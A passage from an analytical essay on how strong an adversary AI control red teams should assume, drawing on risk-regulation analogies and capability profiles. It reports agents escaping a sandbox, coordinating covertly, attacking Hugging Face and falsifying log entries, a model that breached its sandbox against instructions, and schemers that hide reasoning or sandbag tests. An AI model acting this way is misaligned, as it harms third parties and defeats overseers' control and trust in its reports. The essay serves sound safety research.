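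Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this effect "creeping safety". Control evaluations are less exposed to it in one respect, because the red team measures its success rate directly, and that rate can't exceed 100%, however many advantages the team has. Those advantages may also overlap. For example, an attacker that has practised against a monitor for a month may gain little from reading the monitor's instructions. A developer can check for this overlap by removing one advantage and rerunning the test.

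Adam Finkel, a risk researcher, replied in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* that the critics exaggerated. They had claimed that if an assessor multiplies five estimates, each with a 5% chance of being too low, the product has only about a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low. Finkel pointed out that this counts only the case where all five are too low. The product can also be too low if one estimate is far below the truth and the other four are too high. For three inputs with a lognormal distribution, a common skewed distribution, he put the true chance at about 1 in 500.

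On a logarithmic scale, an estimate with a 5% chance of being too low lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying n independent, equally uncertain inputs adds their logarithms, which makes the margin n times as large but the standard deviation only √n times as large. The combined estimate therefore lies 1.645 × √n standard deviations above the middle. For three inputs, its chance of being too low is roughly Finkel's 1 in 500. But he compared that with the critics' figure for five inputs, for which the correct chance is about 1 in 8,500. The critics were wrong by a factor of several hundred, though the combined estimate was still far more cautious than any of its inputs.

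Finkel's better reply is that an estimate can be reasonable even if it is very unlikely to be too low, because rare cases may account for most of the harm. The five independent assumptions all hold about 3% of the time. If the chance of catastrophe is 40% when they all hold and 0.1% otherwise, about 93% of the total risk comes from that 3%, and a developer that dismissed the combination as far-fetched would ignore nearly all of the risk. We can't tell from the joint probability alone whether the risk from misalignment is distributed this way.

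Finkel adds that excessive caution in one part of an assessment can make up for an omission elsewhere. Engineers add safety margins partly to cover failures that nobody has thought of. A red team will probably miss some attacks too, and giving it an unrealistic advantage might compensate for them. But there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

He also concedes to the critics that the same cautious rule can exaggerate one risk greatly and another hardly at all, which makes the risks hard to compare. He grants that it can discourage research too. If an agency always uses the most alarming animal study, a company has no reason to pay for another. Similarly, if a red team always assumed perfect coordination regardless of what measurements showed, an AI developer would have little reason to measure whether its models can coordinate.

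### When caution makes things less safe

Being more cautious about one risk than another nearly distorted a decision about lead in petrol. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency decided to tighten its limit on lead, and critics objected that this could increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. As Nichols and Zeckhauser explain, the agency had estimated the benzene risk from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, and had made cautious assumptions throughout. It had estimated the harm from lead only at or near levels already found in people's blood. Comparing the two estimates could have blocked a measure that might have prevented 5,000 deaths a year, but it didn't, partly because the benzene risk looked small even when exaggerated.

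Suppose an AI developer assumes a nearly perfect adversary when it tests its safeguards against scheming, but uses its best guess to estimate the danger of human misuse. It could then overestimate the risk of scheming relative to misuse, and might move staff from misuse to scheming even though misuse is the larger risk.

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns that over-conservatism can be "the enemy of safety". If engineers overestimate the danger of an accident, they may require extra inspections that expose workers to avoidable radiation. Complicated requirements can also delay the dismantling of an old plant, so the hazard stays in place longer.

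In one of the guide's examples, specialists briefly studied a store of self-heating radioactive packages and reported that they could not prove that a ventilation failure would cause no release. The safety team then spent weeks planning for a release, and concluded that the store needed another fan, a separate generator and strict new instructions for its operators. When the specialists later did a more detailed analysis, they found that no release could reasonably occur. People also commonly give a red team another advantage because they can't rule out that a misaligned AI would have it, but sometimes they can't rule it out only because nobody has looked very hard.

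In another case, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out. When they tested it, the door still opened, because the real radiation was too weak to trigger the lock. According to the guide, such events can discredit the whole safety process. Similarly, Nichols and Zeckhauser expected that some officials who know their risk estimates are inflated would start to discount them and decide according to what was affordable or politically convenient.

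Nichols and Zeckhauser's remedy was to use the expected risk. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it causes cancer in 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. A developer could likewise test its safeguards against a weaker and a stronger adversary and weight the two success rates by how likely each adversary is. But those likelihoods are hard to estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that regulators had no objective way to judge the probabilities at several critical steps in cancer assessment, and would have to ask multiple experts for their opinions.

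The nuclear guide's simpler rule for calculations that multiply many uncertain quantities is to set about two of them at a high value, around the 95th percentile, and leave the rest at their averages. Red teams can't apply this rule directly, because there is no obvious average between copies of a model that can coordinate and copies that can't. But the guide also says that conservatism is most important near a "cliff edge", where a small change in an assumption leads to a much worse outcome. Secret coordination may be a cliff edge for a developer whose models monitor each other, since all of that monitoring could fail at once. Slightly better knowledge of the monitor's instructions may make much less difference, so a developer could reasonably be less pessimistic about it.

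## What happens when the adversary is assumed too weak?

If a developer concludes that a safeguard works because a weak red team failed to break it, the developer may give the model more access and discover how weak the test was only when something goes wrong.

Suppose that half of all safeguards are sound. A strong red team breaks 90% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones, while a weak team breaks 10% of the unsound ones and 1% of the sound ones. If a safeguard survives the strong team, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 90%. If it survives the weak team, the chance rises only to 52%, so the developer learns almost nothing.

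Underestimating the adversary is more dangerous when the model has more opportunities to attack. Suppose a developer will accept about a 10% chance that at least one attack succeeds during deployment. If the red team succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the developer can allow the model about 100 opportunities to attack. But if the deployed model would succeed once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

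This error is also harder to notice than assuming too strong an adversary, which shows up every month in reviewers' wages and delayed work. A developer that assumes too weak an adversary saves money and sees no sign of the mistake until an attack succeeds and somebody detects it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In each task, the model must attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each use software tools to work on a task. This was a test of ability, not a control evaluation, and no red team had told the agents to attack OpenAI's safeguards. But OpenAI still had to decide how strong an attacker those safeguards should withstand.

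The main safeguard was a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" it, but doesn't explain what kind of attacker the testers assumed. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its network controls balanced security and usefulness according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". For example, agents could reach an internal service that supplied extra software because some tasks needed it.

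OpenAI had underestimated the threat in at least two ways. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the supporting service and reached the internet through it. They also found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

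A test on a few isolated agents could easily have missed this danger. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, a trial with 100 agents has a 99% chance of ending without an escape, while a run with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of at least one. And if the agents can share what they find, a single discovery may be enough to let all of them out.

OpenAI had several chances to revise its assumptions before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 security staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on July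 7. By the next day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

Balesni and colleagues propose a control evaluation in which the red team attacks again after every repair. If OpenAI had done this with the same model before resuming its tests, it might have found the next flaw in time. It only had evidence that its repairs stopped the attack it had already seen.

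Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until July 20, after a separate alert about its own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A stronger red team would have solved only part of the problem, because some employees already had evidence of what the agents could do and the leaders responsible for the response in July did not understand its significance.

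### Why the monitors were not running

OpenAI doesn't say that underestimating its models was the reason it left its monitoring off, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because it was testing cyber abilities. This reason makes sense for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, since the filter would hide the ability being tested. It makes less sense for a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and alerts staff without interrupting the model.

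OpenAI already ran monitors of this kind on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says it had historically focused them on internal coding rather than research workloads. This gap may mean that OpenAI didn't expect its agents to break out, but it could also be the result of habit or unclear responsibility. The sandbox is better evidence that OpenAI underestimated its models, because the company acknowledges that it needed stronger controls given the abilities they had shown.

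As a result, the most capable models ran with some of the weaker safeguards. OpenAI's customers used models with protective instructions, filters and, in some cases, a second model that reviewed risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.

OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the monitors available in July might have done worse. Someone also has to respond to an alert by stopping the run, which didn't happen after the alert in June.

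The agents weren't hard to catch, either. They often wrote openly that they were acting outside their task, and they did little to disguise their reasoning. Catching them shows only that a monitor can catch an adversary that barely tries to hide.

The agents tampered with some records of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside OpenAI, found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all of these were small and obvious tests. The two accounts may differ because they concern different logs. A developer whose monitor relies on such records should find out whether its agents can alter them.

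### How strong these agents were

Most of Shlegeris's assumptions about the adversary would have been too pessimistic for these agents. The agents were mostly trying to get a good score on a test, not to defeat the safeguards, and they misunderstood how the test worked. They had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents didn't need the information they attacked Hugging Face to get.

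They did coordinate on a large scale, though not very well. They divided up work and gave each other orders, but they also interfered with each other's projects, and a few refused to take part. All of this happened through messages that people could later read. We therefore learn little from the incident about whether copies of a model can coordinate without a visible channel, which is the ability Shlegeris was least sure about.

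OpenAI's safeguards failed against an adversary less hostile, less well informed and less secretive than the one in Redwood's experiments. This supports the view that OpenAI assumed too weak an adversary, but it doesn't show that developers need to assume one as strong as Shlegeris does, since monitors already in use elsewhere at OpenAI might have been enough.

The incident is also not a known case of scheming. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and an agent could have more than one. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. None of these motives is a long-term hidden aim. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people.

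However, the investigators couldn't rule one out. They had six days at OpenAI and more text than people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it may have made mistakes or even misled them. They also didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can buy. When OpenAI later reran the benchmark with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. So ordinary customers' agents are probably much less likely to behave this way. But the incident shows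 that a model can attack its safeguards without scheming, and a developer that prepares only for schemers could overlook that risk.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the attack, describes a similar mistake on a smaller scale. OpenAI had let some of its staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and soon saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

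In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the competition's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

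The older models had made the sandbox look stronger than it was, because they didn't spend long trying to get out. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in each hour of searching, it will succeed 1% of the time if it stops after an hour and 63% of the time if it continues for 100 hours. A developer that has measured the model's skill correctly could therefore still assume too weak an adversary by allowing for too few attempts.

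OpenAI also found that its existing controls judged actions one at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can pause it. It then restored limited access with deliberately conservative safeguards, which it later adjusted to interrupt people less. Several weeks later, it had seen no further serious circumvention.

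This mistake did OpenAI much less harm than the one behind the Hugging Face attack, partly because few people were using the model and OpenAI was monitoring them. OpenAI had learned that a persistent model would look for flaws its predecessors had missed. It applied that lesson to internal use, but did not switch on these new safeguards for the ExploitGym cyber evaluation.

### Comparing the two errors

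A simple calculation can help a developer choose between a weaker and a stronger assumed adversary. Let p be the chance that the model is as strong as the stronger adversary, and q the chance that it schemes. Let L be the added loss if such a model schemes and the developer has prepared only for the weaker adversary, and C the added cost of preparing for the stronger one. The developer should plan for the stronger adversary if

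p × q × L > C

The left side is the expected loss that the stronger safeguards would prevent. Dividing both sides by q × L gives a threshold for p of C / (q × L). If C is $10 million, L is $10 billion and q is 1%, the threshold is 10%. The other rows in this table change one or more of these invented figures.

| Added cost, C | Added loss, L | Chance of scheming, q | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
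| $10 million | $10 billion | 1% | 10% |
| $10 million | $10 billion | 10% | 1% |
| $10 million | $10 billion | 0.1% | 100% |
| $100 million | $10 billion | 1% | 100% |
| $10 million | $1 trillion | 1% | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 100%, the stronger safeguards break even only if the developer is certain that it faces the stronger adversary. A tenfold change in the cost or the chance of scheming can reverse the decision, so neither error is always worse.

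The figure for q should be the chance that a model this strong would scheme, which may differ from the average for all models. If the average is 1% but the chance for the strongest models is 4%, the threshold for p falls from 10% to 2.5%.

The Hugging Face incident suggests another correction, because q leaves out attacks by models that aren't scheming. Suppose a sufficiently strong model also has a 20% chance of attacking its safeguards just to finish a task, and that such an attack would cause $100 million of damage. This adds $20 million to the $100 million already expected from scheming, and lowers the threshold from 10% to about 8%. The added risk could determine whether an inexpensive safeguard that mainly stops the smaller attacks is worth using.

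Whether stronger safeguards are worth buying also depends on whose losses the developer counts. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage to another company. If a developer would bear only $500 million of a $10 billion loss and q is 1%, spending $10 million on stronger safeguards would save it at most $5 million in expectation. It would have no financial reason to buy them however high p was, even though society as a whole would be better off with them whenever p was above 10%.

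### Permanent losses and unknown probabilities

Caution at the start makes sense because a developer can later stop paying for unnecessary reviewers but can't recall stolen model weights. Suppose a developer expects to know within three months whether its model is as strong as it fears, and a scheming model would attack within those months. Starting with the stronger safeguards costs $2.5 million, a quarter of the annual $10 million, and the developer pays the rest only if the model proves strong. The threshold for p then falls from 10% to about 3%. This approach works less well against a patient schemer, which could deliberately do badly in the tests and wait for the developer to relax its safeguards.

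Some harms are so large that the calculation is no longer useful. If L is $1,000 trillion, perhaps to represent a catastrophe that ends civilisation, the threshold for p is one in a million. No test could show that p is below that, so the developer would have to buy every $10 million safeguard that might help, including some that work against each other. The developer might instead set a limit on the probability of catastrophe and look for the cheapest way to stay below it, but would still need estimates of p and q.

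Those estimates may be very uncertain. If p is between 2% and 50% and q is between 0.1% and 10%, the expected loss from a $10 billion disaster is between $200,000 and $500 million. A developer with a $10 million decision to make could justify either choice by picking convenient numbers from these ranges.

Using the geometric mean of a range can also be misleading. If q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, its expected value is about 5%. With C at $10 million and L at $10 billion, the threshold for p is then about 2%. A developer that used the geometric mean, 1%, would set the threshold at 10% and might reject safeguards worth buying.

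It can be easier to work backwards from the decision. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance (p) that its model is as strong as the stronger adversary, preparing only for the weaker one makes sense only if the chance that such a model would scheme (q) is below 0.2%, or one in 500. Critics can then ask what evidence the developer has for that. Developers cannot yet measure q reliably, but they can test a model's capabilities, so they have a better chance of narrowing the range for p.

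## Can the red team be matched to the model's measured abilities?

If a developer can test what its model can do, it can use the results to set the red team's limits. The red team then gets every advantage the model could plausibly have, but none that good evidence rules out. In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Redwood Research proposed a series of AI control levels, in which the red team gets more advantages as models become more capable.

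Soto describes control measures as raising the level of ability a model needs to cause a particular harm. A model that could easily steal its own weights from an unguarded company may be unable to do so once the company monitors it. On this view, a control evaluation has to show that, with the safeguards in place, causing the harm takes more ability than the model being tested has. The developer gains little by showing that it takes more ability than any imaginable model would have.

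The developer starts with a capability profile, which describes what the model can and cannot do and how uncertain each measurement is. Soto's objection to training in a skill that the model certainly lacks applies to every ability in the profile. The red team has to accept any limit that the tests establish conclusively, but it can assume the model has an ability if the tests leave room for doubt.

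A model's abilities can change after they are measured, because developers keep training their models. If a red team can teach the model a skill in an afternoon, the model might gain the same skill by accident in the developer's next update. The profile should therefore allow for what the model could learn before the next round of tests.

### When the red team's strength starts to matter

Balesni and colleagues describe three arguments a developer can try in turn. The developer can first argue that the model cannot scheme. If that fails, it can argue that a scheming model could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tried to stop it. If that fails too, it has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model. Only this last argument depends on the strength of the red team, because the other two rely on tests of the model's abilities.

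According to Balesni and colleagues, a model must meet three conditions to scheme. It must realise that someone with opposing goals can influence whether it gets what it wants. It must then conclude that it should play along for now, evade or disempower its overseers, or change their goals, and be able to act on that conclusion. They also distinguish models by how easily people could notice this reasoning. It may be visible in the text the model writes, disguised within that text, or hidden altogether, for example because it happens in the model's internal activity.

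The argument that a model could not cause harm may hold for one job but not another. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman persuasion skills, which it could not use if the company only had it classify items and gave it no space to write out its reasoning. So a profile has to describe a model in a particular job, and even that may be too coarse. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reports that Four Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, can imagine an AI agent having access to a database for one task and losing it minutes later for another. A red team playing that agent would need its own access to change the same way.

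When the first two arguments fail, the developer still has the evidence it collected for them. A model that can scheme may be bad at coordinating with its copies, or unable to plan without writing the plan down. Balesni and colleagues treat the argument from safeguards as another inability argument that takes the safeguards into account. Although the developer can no longer claim that its model is incapable of harm, it can still claim that there are particular things the model can't do, and limit the red team accordingly.

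Developers may soon need to fall back on this. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that inability arguments were appropriate for the models of the time but might stop applying soon. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers point out that the company is trying to improve many of the abilities that would undermine this argument, because they make its products more useful. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a similar argument but notes that any future version would probably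 leave it out.

In an essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris suggests that schemers may arrive in three stages. Early schemers would lack some of the abilities that his red teams assume, later ones would have them all, and eventually schemers would be far more powerful. Matching the red team to the model helps most with early schemers, because once a model has all the assumed abilities, a matched red team gets the same permissions as his. If the early stage lasts for years, careful measurement could save a developer a lot of unnecessary review, but if it lasts six months, the developer may still be building its tests when the stage ends.

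### Levels that companies already use

AI companies already tie their safeguards to measured ability, though less finely than a full profile would.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when its awareness of its deployment setting and its ability to get around basic oversight are high enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind then periodically reassesses the risk from misalignment and adds safeguards if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. The framework also sets two higher, "critical" levels for AI research ability. A model reaches one when the company has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that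 improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. These levels call for stronger safeguards and a safety case.

At the tracked level, the company may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. A control evaluation can't support that judgement, because the red team makes the model hostile on purpose.

Google DeepMind's plan for controlling the agents it uses internally comes closer to a profile, because it rates two abilities separately. Shah and Flynn (2026) explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* that an agent's ability to evade detection determines which of four levels of detection it needs, and its ability to carry out attacks determines which of three levels of prevention and response. A monitor can read a model's reasoning while it is in readable text, but if the model learns to hide its reasoning, the company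 will have to analyse its behaviour and perhaps its inner workings. Reviewers can check low-risk, reversible actions after they happen, but safeguards need to block a major cyberattack beforehand. The plan treats every agent as potentially misaligned while trying to be realistic about its abilities. According to Kahn, the company calls the plan version 0.1 and hopes to make it part of the wider framework.

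OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires more safeguards as capability rises. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. If the model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. OpenAI also introduced stricter security controls for its more capable models, including isolated testing environments and restricted network access.

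OpenAI did this because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It had not established that Astra had them. Google DeepMind uses the same words to define its tracked level. Both companies respond to the most that their model might be able to do, rather than to their best guess of what it can do.

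Matching the red team to the model would apply that rule to the adversary as well as to the safeguards. If a company strengthens its safeguards for each new model but keeps the same red team, the red team will probably succeed less often each time. The company could mistake this for progress even if each new model is better than the last at defeating safeguards.

### A worked profile

Suppose a company uses a coding assistant whose copies check each other's work. A successful attack takes four steps. The model must know enough about the safeguards to find a weak point, plan the attack without writing anything people could read, get past the copy that checks its work, and carry it out without a mistake. For each step, the testers give a best estimate of the model's chance of success and an upper bound, the highest figure they think the evidence allows. The figures in this example are invented.

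| Ability | Best estimate | Upper bound | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of safeguards | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Unseen planning | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Coordination between copies | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| Reliable execution | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Whole attack | 0.03% | 4% | 100% |

The bottom row is the product of the four figures above it. This is correct if the attack needs every step and each figure is the chance of completing that step after completing the earlier ones.

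To play the adversary in the upper-bound column, the red team would give the model the documents it might see at work and some details it might guess. People could write the attack plan, but it could be no better than one the model might devise unobserved. Copies of the model could share a signal in 40% of the runs, and the model would have to carry out every attack itself. Shlegeris's tests, which limit only execution, match none of the columns. His red team would succeed between 10% and 25% of the time.

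Now suppose the company will accept a success rate of up to 5%, and wants to know whether it can save money by no longer having the copies check each other. Without this check, an attack needs only the other three steps. The answer depends on the red team:

- If the company uses its best estimates, the success rate rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. The check looks unnecessary, so the company drops it.
- If it uses the upper bounds, the rate rises from 4% to 10%, so it keeps the check.
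- If the red team has no limits, the rate is 100% either way, and the check looks useless.

The best estimates may well be right, but a company that relied on them would be removing a safeguard because it had failed to find an ability that its tests had only narrowed to an eightfold range. Relying on the upper bounds is more cautious, and the company could still use the assistant.

A profile can also show which ability is most worth measuring better. If a new test lowered the upper bound for coordination from 40% to 10%, the success rate for the whole attack would fall from 4% to 1%. A test that lowered the upper bound for execution to its best estimate would reduce the rate only to 1.6%.

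If the four abilities are unrelated, the 4% figure may exaggerate the danger, as the compounded estimates in cancer regulation did.

### Abilities in combination

Multiplying the probabilities could also underestimate the model, because one ability can replace another. A model that knows little about its safeguards may be able to work out what a sensible company would use. Suppose that either good knowledge or good planning is enough for the attack, and that the two are independent. At the upper bounds, the model has a 90% chance of having at least one and a 40% chance of having both. The whole attack then succeeds 9% of the time, which is above the company's limit, instead of 4%.

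Balesni and colleagues suggest that developers draw a graph showing which relevant abilities depend on or influence others, then design tests to cover it. They note that evaluators usually leave this graph implicit, and that there is no agreed way to make sure it is complete.

A red team avoids some of this difficulty by attacking with all the abilities at once and counting how often it succeeds. Four abilities at two levels each make 16 possible adversaries, but the company can start with the one that has every ability at its upper bound. If the safeguards stop that adversary's best attacks, they will also stop the other 15. The company needs to test the others only if the safeguards fail and it wants to know which ability allowed the attack to succeed.

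Matching the red team to the model's measured abilities doesn't help if the model gets an ability from somewhere else. Balesni and colleagues note that a malicious person or another AI system could fine-tune a model to carry out a plan it could not have come up with itself. They also describe an AI that poisons its successor's training data, for example with knowledge of the developer's safety protocols. Tests of what the model can work out alone would then set the red team's limits too low. A developer that isn't confident its training data is secure has a good reason to let people plan the attack, even if the model plans badly.

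A profile that covers more abilities isn't always safer. If each upper bound has a 5% chance of being too low and the errors are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of four bounds is too low, and a 40% chance with ten. Caution about the other abilities may make up for one low bound when an attack needs every ability, but if one ability can replace another, a single low bound may make the whole red team too weak.

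### Sharp edges

Levels are easier to administer than profiles, but a small difference in ability can lead to a very different red team. Suppose people may plan attacks for the model only if it scores at least 70 on a planning test. If the test has a standard error of 5 points, a model whose true score is 72 will score below 70 about a third of the time. The red team will then have to rely on the model's own plans, even though its true ability is above the threshold.

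Google DeepMind handles a similar problem with "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A threshold for the planning test would have to allow for both progress between tests and error in the scores. If scores could rise by 4 points a month, the tests are three months apart and a score could be 10 points too low, the threshold should be 70 − 12 − 10 = 48. Any model that scored 48 or more would face the stronger red team until the company had better evidence.

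Google DeepMind's framework allows it to test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the existing buffer. It can also update the threshold when a model has crossed it but still seems far from the critical level. This change makes sense if the original threshold was badly chosen. But a company rushing to release a model could use this option to delay stronger safeguards, so it should have to explain what new evidence justifies the change.

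Smaller steps would make these errors less serious. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and a company could likewise extend its red team's permissions gradually. For example, it could give the red team five more minutes to plan each time the model's score rose by a few points. This works well for planning time but less well for coordination, because a secret signal that copies of the model can rely on may be far more dangerous than one they usually miss.

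A level can also combine abilities in the wrong way. In its argument about Gemini, Google DeepMind treated a model as safe if it lacked either stealth or situational awareness. The outside reviewers objected that one change can cause enormous damage without any stealth if it gets through ordinary checks. Two past software failures were very damaging even though nobody was trying to hide anything. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

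Neither example settles the argument. The reviewers define severe harm as including losses above $1 billion, so Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet their definition. The CrowdStrike failure does meet it, but Shah and colleagues reserve the term for incidents that significantly harm humanity, a much stricter standard. Still, the two accidents show why a red team that plays a clumsy model should test every way a single change could do great damage. A company that limited the red team because its model was bad at hiding might never examine those possibilities.

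### Weighting several kinds of model

A rival approach is to consider several kinds of untrusted model and assign a probability to each, instead of building one adversary from the upper bounds. The last factor in the formula from Balesni and colleagues is the chance of an unacceptable outcome if the model schemes. This is an average over the different schemers that the model might turn out to be:

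P(unacceptable outcome | scheming) = Σ P(kind | scheming) × P(unacceptable outcome | kind)

The symbol Σ means that the developer calculates the product for each kind of schemer and adds the results. Suppose the developer can use only one of two monitors, either one that reads the model's written reasoning or one that examines its actions. This table uses the three kinds of schemer that Balesni and colleagues distinguish, with invented numbers.

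| How the model reasons about scheming | Probability, if it schemes | Attack success if the monitor reads reasoning | Attack success if the monitor examines actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| In disguise | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| Hidden | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| Weighted average | | 5.8% | 10.6% |

If the tests can't rule out hidden reasoning, a red team matched to the upper bound on the model's abilities plays a schemer whose reasoning is hidden. The developer then chooses the monitor that examines actions, because it lowers that schemer's success rate from 40% to 15%. The weighted average favours the monitor that reads reasoning, because it is excellent against the most likely kind of schemer. A developer who uses the weighted average therefore gives more credit to the kind of cheap safeguard that Shlegeris's tests undervalue.

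But the developer has to estimate the probabilities. If it gave the three kinds probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average would be 14.5% for reading reasoning and 11.6% for examining actions, and it would make the opposite choice. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which set of probabilities is closer to the truth. The developer also needs a separate red team result for each kind of schemer, so it has to run more tests and has more chances to run one badly.

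Testers can use a profile to narrow the range. If they showed conclusively that the model could not reason about scheming without writing something down, the developer could remove the bottom row and rescale the other probabilities, which would lower the average for reading reasoning to 4%. A sensible compromise might be to use measured upper bounds to decide whether a set of safeguards is good enough, then use rough probabilities to choose between the sets that pass.

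### The schemers that training leaves behind

Training a model against scheming can make probabilities like these out of date, because the training tends to remove the clumsy schemers first. The table below covers 100 imaginary cases in which the model would have schemed before the training.

| How the model reasons about scheming | Cases before training | Share that training eliminates | Cases left |
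|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly | 80 | 90% | 8 |
| In disguise | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Hidden | 5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | 80% | 20 |

If the model originally had a 10% chance of scheming, it now has a 2% chance. But hidden schemers make up 23% of the remaining cases, compared with 5% before. With the monitor that reads reasoning, a schemer's chance of success almost triples, from 5.8% to 16.9%. The overall risk still falls, from 0.58% to 0.34%, so the training was worthwhile. But the developer should now switch to the monitor that examines actions, which would hold the success rate to 11.9%.

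Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor as a training signal could teach an AI to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up. In the example, training seems to cure 72 visible schemers. If one in ten of those had instead become a hidden schemer, the overall risk with the monitor that reads reasoning would be 0.63%, slightly higher than before training.

A sound upper bound would still hold, because it covers everything the model can do, whether or not it schemes. But best estimates based on schemers caught in earlier tests would describe the clumsy kind that training has mostly removed. The developer should therefore measure the model's abilities again after any training against scheming, but the schemers that remain are also the ones most likely to get away with sandbagging those tests.

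## Can a model's abilities be measured well enough?

Developers can match a red team to a model's abilities only if they can measure those abilities accurately. Testers underestimate a model if their prompts and tools are poor or if the model is sandbagging. They overestimate it if the training they use to bring out an ability teaches the model something it couldn't already do. An underestimate leads the developer to use a red team that is too weak, while an overestimate makes the developer too pessimistic about its safeguards.

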